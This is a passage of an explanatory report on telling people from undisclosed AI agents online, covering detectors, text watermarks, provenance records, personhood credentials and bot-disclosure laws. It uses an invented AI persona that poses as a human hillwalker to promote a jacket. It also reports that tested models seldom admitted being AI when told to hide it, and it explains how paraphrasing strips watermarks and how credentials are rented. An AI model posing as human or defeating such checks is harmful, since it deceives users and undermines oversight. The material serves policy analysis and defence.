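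This distinction matters for claims about how much of a site is fake. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for machine-generated text in 51 Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024. The text they identified attracted about as much engagement as human writing, and sometimes more. Their method measured text, so some of the posts presumably came from people who used AI to help describe a problem, and not all of them should be counted as the work of bots.

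A low count can also mislead. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined whether AI posts were hiding a fall in human ones. Posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 had almost the same Fast-DetectGPT scores as those from 2021 and 2022. For longer posts, this is some evidence that AI had not replaced human writing. But the detector could not reliably recognise AI-written comments, so their unchanged scores are only weak evidence.

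Text that mixes human and AI writing is even harder to classify. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), detectors do poorly on short passages, on text where a person and an AI take turns, and on AI sentences that a person has edited. Unless the text carries a watermark, it may contain no definite sign of AI use.

To establish that software runs an account, a moderator needs evidence about what the account does, such as MJ Rathbun's activity day and night.

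### Evidence for a warning, a ban and a court case

How sure a moderator should be depends on what happens to a real person if the moderator is wrong. A private request to confirm that a human runs the account might take an honest member a minute. A flag that is right 27% of the time could justify that request, at least if there is more than one way to respond, so that people who dictate or use privacy software can still confirm. The site should also record who has passed, or people whose style triggers false flags will keep getting the same request. A public "suspected bot" label needs much stronger evidence, because other members will treat it as a verdict.

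Someone who is banned can lose friends, customers or years of posts. Even at the better error rate in the first example, a platform that banned every flagged account would ban 4,900 people. Trokhymovych and colleagues oppose using their detectors for automatic bans and want a human to review any punishment. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that platforms could use software and user reports together to choose which accounts junior moderators see, and have senior staff take the difficult cases.

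The reviewer needs evidence beyond the score, preferably evidence that could not be wrong for the same reason. For Jen, this might be a run of posts with no break for sleep, along with a story about wearing the jacket two winters before it went on sale. The account holder should be told about the evidence and have a chance to answer it, so that someone who had just bought the jacket and misremembered a date could explain the mistake.

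In court, a detector's score is weak evidence by itself. Chambers and Kelley point out that a plagiarism checker can show the passage that someone copied, whereas an AI detector's result has no source to check it against. A lawyer could also mislead a jury by calling a detector "98% accurate", because jurors might think a flagged account has a 98% chance of being a bot. On the imagined site, that chance was 53% for an account flagged by TRACE-Bot.

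American civil cases usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A flag that is right 79% of the time does not necessarily meet even the civil standard, because that figure depends on a base rate that nobody has measured for most sites. The figure also describes flagged accounts as a group, while a court has to decide about one person.

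California's bot law requires proof of an intent to mislead as well as proof that Jen is automated, while the FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials does not require proof of automation. Either case would be much stronger with the marketing firm's invoice, the instructions that gave Jen her biography, or server records linking her account to the firm. A detector's flag could help an investigator decide whose records to request.

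## Can provenance tools and proofs of personhood separate people from agents?

A detector infers from fellside_jen's words and habits whether software runs her account. A *provenance tool* relies instead on a record that somebody attached to the content or the account, such as a hidden watermark or a country label. A *proof of personhood* is evidence that a unique human is behind an account, ideally without revealing who that person is. Each of these shows something narrower than whether Jen is a person.

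| What the tool concerns | Examples | What a genuine result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Content | SynthID watermark, C2PA record | A certain AI model, camera or program produced the text or file |
| Account origin | X's country labels | The account has probably connected from a certain country |
| Human presence | Passkey, World ID | Somebody unlocked a device, or a unique person once enrolled |
| Agent identity | Signed web request | The request came from whoever holds a certain key |

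### Watermarks in text

Google adds a statistical watermark called SynthID to the text its Gemini chatbot writes. A language model normally picks the next word, or token, at random according to its probability. SynthID turns this choice into a knockout tournament, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). Software uses a secret key and the previous four tokens to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round. In a three-round tournament, the model first draws eight candidates in the usual way, so a likely token may be drawn more than once. Each round pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher score from each pair, breaking ties at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

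Someone with the key can check a text by recalculating its tokens' scores and averaging them. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text. Readers don't notice the watermark. When Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without it, users gave both kinds a thumbs-up almost equally often.

A short text contains too few scores to be sure whether it is watermarked. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds per token, so a 20-token text has 600 scores. An unwatermarked text of that length would average 0.52 or more by chance about one time in six, compared with about one time in a thousand at 200 tokens. A moderator would again have to pool many of Jen's posts.

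The tournament also works only if the candidate words differ. If the model is nearly certain of the next word, all eight candidates are the same and the winner carries no mark. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, calls predictable text such as code and factual answers "fundamentally unwatermarkable". Jen's stories about her knees would be easier to mark because their wording is less predictable.

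Rewording removes most watermarks of this kind because it replaces the chosen tokens. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) had a small language model paraphrase watermarked texts. Of 59 paraphrases whose originals had a detectable SynthID watermark, 58 lost it. The detector failed to recognise the watermark in 24 of the 30 original texts, but it classed those as uncertain, so the failure may be due more to the chosen cut-off than to the watermark. Tamim and Khan tested an open-source version of SynthID, not Google's own system. A larger study they cite, by Liang and colleagues, detected SynthID in 99.8% of unaltered texts and in about half after moderate paraphrasing. After a single rewrite by ChatGPT, detection rates for all ten watermarks in that study fell below 30%.

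Tamim and Khan's detector also found a watermark in 10 of 184 (5.4%) human-written texts that had been paraphrased. At that rate, most flags on a site with few bots would be wrong.

Newer watermarks may survive paraphrasing better. *SAMark* (2026) describes one that marks the meaning of a passage instead of its individual words. In laboratory tests, stronger paraphrasing reduced detection of the SynthID watermark from 23.8% to 10.4%, but hardly affected the new one. However, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that watermarks that survive editing are also easier to forge. Someone could add a forged watermark to a human participant's post and get that person banned as an AI.

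The marketing firm behind Jen could avoid watermark detection by choosing a model that doesn't watermark its text. AI companies have no common watermarking standard, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, may be able to delete the watermarking step from the code. The absence of a watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote a post. A watermark, like a text detector's flag, also doesn't show that software runs the account.

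Some deceptions involve no AI-written text. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, imagine many AI-run accounts that only repost what real people have written. Every post would correctly pass as human-written, but the message would seem more popular than it was.

### Signed records for pictures and videos

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for recording how someone made a picture or video. A camera, editing program or AI generator attaches the record to the file and signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether anyone has changed either one since. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the record is complete, because an editing program could sign a record that omits the use of AI.

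Provenance tools could help if Jen posted an AI-generated photograph of her wet jacket. They would do little about her written comments, since text that someone types or pastes into a comment box normally carries no record of its origin.

The provenance record is also easy to lose by accident. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere, or cropping it, removed the information many platforms rely on.

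Even when the record survives, platforms often fail to show it. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own AI tools. Some platforms read the C2PA record but did not show users the result.

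Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

IPTC (2026), the body behind a rival way of storing the same information, attributes much of the remaining failure to poor coordination. Instagram seemed to read IPTC's labels but not C2PA's, while LinkedIn seemed to read only C2PA's. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret the version of C2PA that Google used. Companies could presumably fix this fairly quickly, and a legal duty to mark AI output, such as the EU's, gives them a reason to.

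The audits covered the easiest case, in which large companies made the tools and nobody tried to remove the marks. An operator can remove them by saving the file before posting it. The audits also measured whether labels appeared, not whether people who saw them were harder to deceive.

### Where X's country labels were right and wrong

In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where each account is "based" and, for some accounts, the app store they connect through. Users immediately found apparent impostors. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) reports that @American was based in Pakistan. @MAGANationX, a self-described "Patriot Voice for We The People", was in Eastern Europe. An investigator quoted by Axios (2025) identified several accounts in Thailand supposedly run by Trump-supporting women, and some of those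 accounts later disappeared.

NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, found that some foreign accounts posing as American had been leading spreaders of misleading political claims, including one that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a 2024 presidential debate (Fortune, 2025). Researchers thought most of the accounts' operators wanted money from clicks. Fortune noted that nobody had found evidence linking the newly discovered accounts to foreign governments.

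But the labels were wrong often enough to harm real people. X placed three NBC journalists in countries they had recently visited, and it placed the American author Hank Green in Japan. After the labels came out, the Israeli government denounced "fake 'Gazan' accounts". One of those accounts appears to belong to a man who was in Gaza but whose label mentioned a British app store. He posted a video of himself among the tents in response.

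X acknowledges that travel can affect the location label, and it warns users when it suspects a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a person's location. An anti-Trump page with nearly a million followers carried this warning beside its Austrian label, according to IBTimes UK's *MAGA Panics As New X Feature Exposes Russia-Linked And Foreign-Run Accounts*. The warning doesn't distinguish a foreign operator using a VPN to look American from a dissident using one to stay safe.

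The labels seem most useful when investigators already have another reason for suspicion, because the two together are much stronger evidence than either alone. Darren Linvill of Clemson University had long suspected that Iran controlled certain accounts whose supposedly British owners argued about Scottish independence. One of those accounts now carried the label "Connected via Iran Android App".

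Nobody appears to have measured whether the labels reduced foreign impersonation on X. The labels would not expose Jen. If a British firm runs her, a British label would be correct and would make her more believable on a forum about Scottish hills.

### Passkeys, World ID and personhood credentials

A *passkey* is a secret key that a person's phone or computer stores. When a website asks for it, the person unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs a random number from the website. The website can check the signature but never receives the fingerprint or face. Reddit now asks suspicious accounts to show that a human is present, and it accepts passkeys and Apple's Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. CyberInsider notes that the user has to do something but doesn't need an identity document.

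A successful check is good evidence that somebody performed a gesture on a device at that moment, but it does not show how many accounts that person has. An employee of the marketing firm could presumably unlock a phone once for each of forty personas, then let the software keep posting. Adler and colleagues make the same objection to phone numbers, email addresses and hardware security keys, because one person can acquire many of each.

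World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity, is meant to give each person only one credential. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company. A camera called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, which the system can compare with the codes of people already enrolled. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives a total of about 17.9 million verified people in April 2026, up from about 13 million the previous June.

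The World ID app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but its strongest proof still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Each company that uses World ID chooses which level of proof to require, so a user who sees that someone has "verified with World ID" needs to know which level the company chose.

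*Personhood credentials*, which Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, are a more general version of this idea. They rely on AI being unable to turn up in person or break strong cryptography. A government could, for example, give one credential to each person who has a tax number, without needing biometrics.

The holder of a personhood credential could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that the credential is valid without revealing which one it is. The credential would also produce a different pseudonym for each website, which would stay the same every time the holder used that site. A hillwalking forum could then check whether a person already has an account or has been banned. It could not learn their name or link them to a dating profile, even if the dating site and the government that issued the credential helped.

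Adler and colleagues want several organisations to issue credentials, so that nobody depends on a single issuer, and want each organisation to give a person at most one credential. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers and allows one account per credential, one person could open three accounts. A firm with 40 personas would then need credentials from at least 14 people.

The biggest benefit may be that bans would last. When Radivojevic and colleagues lost a bot account, they registered another. Under this system, an operator whose credentials the forum had banned would have to find another person to get new ones.

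None of these tools shows who wrote the words. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating profile and then hands it over to an AI agent to deceive admirers. They argue that the credential still limits the damage, because the fraudster has one profile instead of hundreds. This is a fair defence against mass deception, but it does not protect the people deceived by that one profile.

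The evidence so far shows that companies are adopting proof of personhood, but not whether it reduces deception. Tinder is extending its World ID checks from Japan to the United States, and Zoom plans to use them against people who impersonate others on video calls. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools intended to protect banks against fraud. The singer Ricardo Arjona reserved some concert tickets in Guatemala for people with a World ID, according to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand*. This shows that a promoter can sell tickets this way, but finding out whether fewer reached scalpers would require comparing resales with those for similar concerts.

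No published study appears to show that passkeys, World ID or personhood credentials have reduced the number of undisclosed agents on any platform. A reduction is hard to show partly because platforms have no standard way to count AI-run accounts, a problem Adler and colleagues raised in 2024. A platform could work around this by letting researchers buy fake engagement before and after it introduces a check. The NATO centre in Riga already buys fake engagement to compare platforms.

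### How people rent out their personhood

The best evidence on whether people will lend their credentials comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in 2019 to give each person one account. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers nearly three years of the network's history.

Every one to three weeks, Idena made all its users worldwide solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. Bots of the time could not solve the puzzles, and hardly anyone could solve them fast enough for more than one account. People who passed received about $2 to $14 in Idena's currency.

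The network also had a defence against the sale of accounts. It locked up a fifth of each user's earnings, and a user who withdrew this money destroyed the account. Anyone who bought an account risked losing it, because the seller could still withdraw the money.

Some organisers therefore had participants keep solving the puzzles, at best for pay, and controlled the accounts themselves instead of buying them. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these organisers "puppeteers". By May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled at least about 40% of all accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. The tests could still have worked as designed, with a real person behind every one of those accounts.

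Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman owned some of its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. But Idena paid people for having an account, which attracted puppeteers in a way that a hillwalking forum would not, so we can't use its figures to predict how many members of such a forum would rent out their credentials.

They do suggest what an operator might have to pay. At $2 to $14 a person, forty people would cost the marketing firm $80 to $560 per round of checks, compared with $4 for phone verification codes. The difference could ruin a spammer who needs thousands of disposable accounts, but a firm whose client makes expensive jackets might treat it as an ordinary business expense.

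World ID has had similar trouble. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* describes reports from 2023 that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register accounts. The company changed its enrolment process and let people reclaim a World ID by having another scan, so a buyer could not be sure of keeping it. The company admitted, in a statement quoted by The Block, that such precautions do not give complete protection. Like Idena's locked earnings, the option to reclaim deters sale better than rental, because a person who receives regular payments has no reason to reclaim the credential.

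Adler and colleagues anticipate "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to software. They propose credentials that expire, regular new checks, and a limit on how many accounts each credential can verify. The limit seems the most promising, because it makes the operator recruit more people. Regular checks did not stop the puppeteers on Idena, who paid users to prove their personhood again every few weeks.

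### Agents that sign their requests

A website may want to recognise shopping assistants and other openly automated agents but be unable to. A user-agent string, like the one Perplexity declined to use for Comet, doesn't solve this because any program can copy it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a signature that others can't forge. The proposal, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, is a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards.

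The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key. Each time the agent requests a page, it sends that address and a signature made with the private key. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can recognise the agent the next time it visits. The signature should expire within 24 hours, which limits how long a thief could reuse a stolen one.

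Meunier and Major write that the protocol "targets honest clients". According to the draft, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", and doesn't show that the agent is harmless or has permission to do what it is doing. An operator can also abandon one web address and start again at another.

Signing is optional, and some companies have good reason not to do it. If Comet signed its requests, Amazon could recognise and block it. Websites can encourage signing, for example by giving easier access to agents that sign. Cloudflare began to accept signed requests in its programme for verified bots in July 2025, according to Crawlbase (2026), which has a commercial interest in web crawling.

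A signature can also be combined with a proof of personhood. Biometric Update reports that World's AgentKit lets an agent act on behalf of a verified human. A marketplace could use such a link to see that five agents belong to one buyer. Without it, the buyer could have four of them make very low offers for a second-hand jacket so that the seller would be more likely to accept a higher offer from the fifth.

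Adler and colleagues argue that even a voluntary system can expose bad agents, because if people with trustworthy agents choose to verify them, anyone who doesn't will look suspicious. This seems plausible in a marketplace where everybody knows that agents do the bargaining. The argument fails on a forum, where human visitors don't sign their requests. If Jen uses an ordinary browser, her unsigned requests will look like everyone else's.

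### The argument over verification

Supporters of personhood credentials mostly defend them by comparing them with the alternatives. CAPTCHAs no longer keep out capable AI. Checks that ask for a selfie with a driving licence collect far more information than a forum needs, and AI can fake the picture. Adler and colleagues fear that if deception gets bad enough, institutions will tie everything people do online to their legal names. A credential that proves only that its holder is a person would be much less intrusive. It could also spare people whom detectors wrongly flag as AI from having to defend themselves repeatedly.

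Critics reply that people have to trust the system before they will speak freely under it. The cryptography may be sound, but most users can't check it, and websites can still track them by other means, such as through their browsers. Losing anonymity would harm a user in a dictatorship more than it would harm Reddit. Some Reddit users said they would leave if verification threatened their anonymity. Reddit CEO Steve Huffman answered that transparency and privacy are compatible, according to CyberInsider.

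A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its opponents. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that whoever controls such a system could shut selected groups out of public debate. Adler's team accepts that this could happen and wants several competing issuers, independent audits and as little stored data as possible. More issuers would give a dissident somewhere else to apply, but each one would also give every operator another credential.

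Personhood credentials would exclude many people even if no government intended it. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to keep one. People can enrol at an Orb without a passport, but they have to live near an Orb or be able to travel to it. Supporters answer that credentials could reach some of the 3.3 billion people who lack an official digital identity for online transactions, if issuers made enrolment easy and offered alternatives. It is hard to say whether credentials would reach them, because no one has tried this on that scale.

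Regulators have objected to how World ID handles personal data. By June 2025, it had faced investigations in Germany and Argentina and bans in Spain and Hong Kong, according to Fortune. The company said it stores no personal or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the user's phone. Some critics will also dislike that the head of a leading AI company co-founded a business that sells protection against AI. Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, say their paper does not endorse World ID.

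To reduce exclusion, they suggest that websites could require credentials only for optional extras, such as a "verified" badge, and leave the basic service open to everyone. This would exclude fewer honest members but do much less to stop Jen. If only one hillwalker in ten has a badge, nobody will wonder why she doesn't. If the forum made the badge compulsory, the marketing firm would have to hire a human, but some real hillwalkers would stop posting.

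## What do disclosure laws require, and has anyone been penalised under them?

Disclosure laws require whoever builds or runs an AI agent to tell people what it is, whereas verification requires people to prove that they are human. California's law took effect in July 2019, several other states have followed, and the EU's began to apply on August 2, 2026. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised an operator specifically for failing to disclose an agent built on a language model.

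The laws differ on almost every point that would matter to the marketing firm behind fellside_jen, the invented hillwalker who recommends a rain jacket.

| Law | Who must comply | When the duty applies | Must the accuser prove intent? | Who can take action | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 (2019) | Anyone using a bot | The bot tries to sell something or sway a vote | Yes | Attorney general and local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |
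| New Jersey (2020) | Anyone using a bot | The bot tries to sell something or sway a vote | Yes | Attorney general | $2,500, rising to $10,000 for repeat offences |
| Utah (2024) | Businesses and licensed professionals | A customer clearly asks, or a professional uses AI for high-risk advice | No | State officials | $2,500 per violation |
| Maine (2025) | Anyone trading with consumers | A reasonable consumer could take the AI for a human | Only for a fine | Attorney general, and customers who lost money | $10,000 per intentional violation |
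| California SB 243 (2026) | Companies offering companion chatbots | A reasonable user could take the chatbot for a human | No | Users who suffered harm | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) (2026) | Providers of AI systems | An AI interacts directly with people and this is not obvious | No | Regulators, on their own initiative or after a complaint | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

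### California's bot law after seven years

SB 1001 requires an intent to deceive people about the content of the message as well as the bot's identity, so it could fail to cover an operator whose bot tells the truth about the product. Suppose the marketing firm collects genuine comments from customers and has Jen repeat them as her own. The firm could argue that everything she says about the jacket is accurate, even though she never used it. A court might well answer that her claimed experience is part of the content.

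California's bot disclosure law sets no fine of its own. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the attorney general can instead use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each post separately, forty undisclosed bot posts promoting a jacket could cost a marketing firm up to $100,000. This route may work less well against political bots, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices and a campaign volunteer may not be running a business.

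People deceived by a bot cannot sue under SB 1001 itself. ABTL (2019), a publication for business trial lawyers, predicted that courts would not read a right to sue into the law, because its legislative history does not mention one. It also found an official estimate that enforcement would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which seems to assume less than one full-time lawyer a year.

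Even that estimate may have been too high. More than seven years after SB 1001 took effect, there appears to be no public enforcement case under it. Officials may have used the law privately, through warning letters or settlements. But a first penalty would probably be easy to find, because it would have interested every law firm that wrote to its clients about the law in 2019.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) proposed a penalty of $1,000 per violation, which specified officials, from the attorney general down to city prosecutors, could seek. The Unfair Competition Law allows a larger penalty, but the bill would let prosecutors seek one for a political bot without having to treat the campaign as a business.

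California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken more interest in AI. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In November 2026 he sued OpenAI. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. Neither accusation concerns a bot that posed as a person.

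### Maine, New Jersey, Utah and companion chatbots

New Jersey largely copied California's test, including the need to prove intent, but wrote the fines into the law itself.

Maine's law would suit a case over Jen much better. It bans using a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with consumers in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. The accuser does not have to show that anything the bot said about the product was false, and the operator's intent matters only if the state wants a fine. The marketing firm could still argue that Jen only chats with hillwalkers and doesn't trade with them, though Maine's consumer law counts advertising as trade.

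In Utah, an ordinary business has to disclose its AI only if a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person. If its chatbot falsely answers that it is human, the business is responsible. Licensed professionals, such as therapists, must disclose AI without being asked when they use it for sensitive advice. Hardly anyone on a hillwalking forum asks whether another member is human, so Jen could post for years in Utah without triggering the duty to disclose.

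California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets individuals sue. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that a business uses only for customer service. A company offering a companion chatbot must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user could be misled. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours.

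This law is a poor fit for Jen's case because the forum does not offer her as a companion. It might fit a dating site that replaced its scripted admirers with AI agents much better. If 10,000 Californians each proved harm and won $1,000, the site would owe $10 million, about six times what Ashley Madison's operators paid in their settlement. Lawyers would therefore have a reason to sue even if the attorney general did not.

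### When the EU requires an AI to identify itself

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, whether or not the AI is selling anything. Ropes & Gray point out that this includes bots in social media comment sections.

In its guidelines of July 20, 2026, the European Commission interprets "interact" as a two-way exchange. The AI must be able to respond to what a person writes or does, though it may start the conversation. The exchange is "direct" if the AI itself sends the message, typically in near real time. Jen replies to questions within the hour, so she almost certainly qualifies.

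Article 50(1) covers only AI systems, which excludes simple scripts such as out-of-office replies and quick answers based on fixed rules. JDI's "Virtual Cupids" and Sendit's 175 or so stock messages would therefore probably fall outside it, even though they deceived many people.

A provider can skip the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, but the Commission interprets this exception narrowly. It must be obvious to an average member of the likely audience, which for a public forum may include children and elderly people. It isn't enough that people know chatbots exist. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. It doesn't cover a helpdesk chatbot whose replies users may take for a person's, and a human profile picture counts against the provider. Invented personal details,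 such as Jen's bad knees and her week in Scotland, would presumably count against it too.

The notice must reach each person no later than their first contact with the AI. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a hidden watermark or a vague word like "assistant". On a forum where new members keep arriving, a permanent label beside Jen's username, like the one Reddit gives permitted bots, would probably comply.

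The final guidelines also cover agents in more detail than the draft did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). When a company that builds a shopping agent can't know whether the agent will write to a human seller or another program, the Commission wants the company to build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. No disclosure is needed when programs deal only with each other.

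### Who is responsible when an operator tells a model to pose as a customer?

Suppose the marketing firm rents access to a general-purpose model, writes software that lets the model read and post on an EU forum, and instructs it to pose as a satisfied customer called Jen. Article 50(1) makes the provider responsible for ensuring that people are told they are interacting with an AI, so the firm has this duty only if it counts as the provider.

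The disclosure duty here probably falls on the marketing firm, which built the system for its own use, so the firm has broken it. The model's developer has not, because Article 50 applies to AI systems, and the Commission only encourages the developers of the models inside them to help with disclosure.

The firm's one remaining argument is that it is not a provider, because a provider puts a system into service "under its own name or trademark" and the firm used Jen's name to conceal its own. A court would presumably not let the firm escape a disclosure rule by concealing itself more thoroughly, but the wording gives the argument some support.

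The result changes if the marketing firm writes no software, and instead subscribes to another company's ready-made browser agent and types in the same instruction. The agent's maker is then the provider and the firm is only a deployer, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. A business can become a provider by modifying another company's system and putting the result into service under its own name, but the Commission's example is modification with new training data. Typing in a paragraph about an invented hillwalker does not seem to be enough.

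So the company that sold the agent may have breached Article 50(1), while the firm that decided to deceive the hillwalkers may not have. The Commission expects providers to keep people informed no matter who uses the system. It also says an AI must disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. The models that Gausen and colleagues tested would have failed this requirement, since they almost never admitted to being AI when instructed not to.

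The agent's maker could answer that its product discloses by default that it is an AI, and that the marketing firm misused it. This defence seems reasonable if the firm had to break a safeguard to stop the disclosure, but it is weak if a one-sentence instruction was enough.

The firm could also avoid Article 50(1) altogether by having an employee properly review each of Jen's replies and post it herself.

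European consumer law covers much of what these arrangements leave out. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from falsely presenting themselves as consumers, and the Commission confirms that the directive still applies under the AI Act. The marketing firm has broken it in all three versions of the story. A regulator would have to show that Jen is not a customer but would not need to prove that she is a machine.

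Deployers do have duties over what they publish. If Jen posts a realistic AI-generated photograph of herself in the jacket, the firm must label it as a deepfake. The Commission gives the example of a video in which a synthetic influencer tries out a sponsored product. Deployers must label AI-generated text only if it informs the public about matters of public interest and has not had a proper human review. That generally excludes advertising, unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, safety or sustainability. The firm might have to label a post in which Jen praises the jacket's recycled lining, but not her post about the leaking shoulder seam.

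The firm can't avoid these rules merely by being based in Britain. The AI Act covers foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU, although incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough by itself. If a forum has many Irish and German members, it would be hard to argue that use in the EU was unforeseeable.

### Marks, fines and regulators

Article 50(2) separately requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video. This requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, but this extension did not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

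Companies can show that they comply with the marking duty by following a voluntary code of practice. More than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI was among them, and in August it said that it had recently extended its marks to audio and that text would follow as standards matured. Agents on forums mostly produce text, and watermarks are easier to remove from text than from other media.

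The maximum fine for breaking any of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. If the marketing firm turns over €1 million a year, each fine can be at most €30,000. It might owe more in California, $100,000 for forty posts, but that case would be much harder to prove.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office is responsible only in certain cases, such as when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A marketing firm that builds Jen on another company's model would normally be supervised by a national authority. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including a rival jacket maker, can complain to a national authority.

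By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement, 高 reports, citing a European Parliament briefing. Ropes & Gray expect that national authorities may interpret the rules differently from one another.

The European Commission's guidance was also late. The Commission approved the text less than two weeks before the duties began, in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), but put off formal adoption until translators had finished the other language versions. In any case, only the EU's Court of Justice can say definitively what Article 50 means.

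The Commission quickly began using its new powers over AI companies. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) reports that it sent information requests to more than 30 of them on September 1. The requests covered safety, security and copyright, but not whether companies' agents had disclosed that they were AI. No fine under Article 50 appears to be public so far.

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act and federal pressure on the states

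The United States has no general federal law that requires an AI agent to identify itself. The closest proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), which Laurel Lee of Florida drafted in July. It would prohibit deliberately hiding or misrepresenting a bot's nature to pass it off as human in connection with a generative AI model or service.

Read by itself, that clause seems to describe Jen. It doesn't mention sales or votes, and it applies even if the bot says nothing false about a product. But the rest of the draft suggests that Lee was thinking mainly of programs that collect material from websites. It defines a bot as software that accesses a website, and lists searching, indexing and scraping as examples. A "stealth bot" is one that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose in a form the website's operator can read, such as an accurate user-agent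 string.

If the marketing firm identified Jen as a bot only in the user-agent string sent to the forum's server, the hillwalkers would never see it. Jen would not be a stealth bot under that definition, and a court would have to decide whether she still illegally appeared to be a human user. The draft is easier to apply to a shopping assistant like Perplexity's Comet. A second ban covers stealth bots that are likely to burden a website's technical or commercial operation, which is close to what Amazon complained about.

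The maximum penalty would be $53,000 per violation, about the same as under the FTC's rule on fake reviews. The FTC and the states could sue, but individuals and websites could not. The draft would also stop the FTC from writing regulations under the Act, so the courts would have to resolve its ambiguities.

The July text was a discussion draft without a bill number. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

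Lee's draft would leave state laws in force, whereas the Trump administration has tried to limit them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that force companies to make disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

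The order criticised a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, not the bot laws. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so California's and Maine's bot laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. A short, factual notice that an account is automated is probably easier to defend under the First Amendment than a long compulsory report. But a state official with a small budget may hesitate to bring the first case under a law that the federal government might challenge.

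### China's labelling rules

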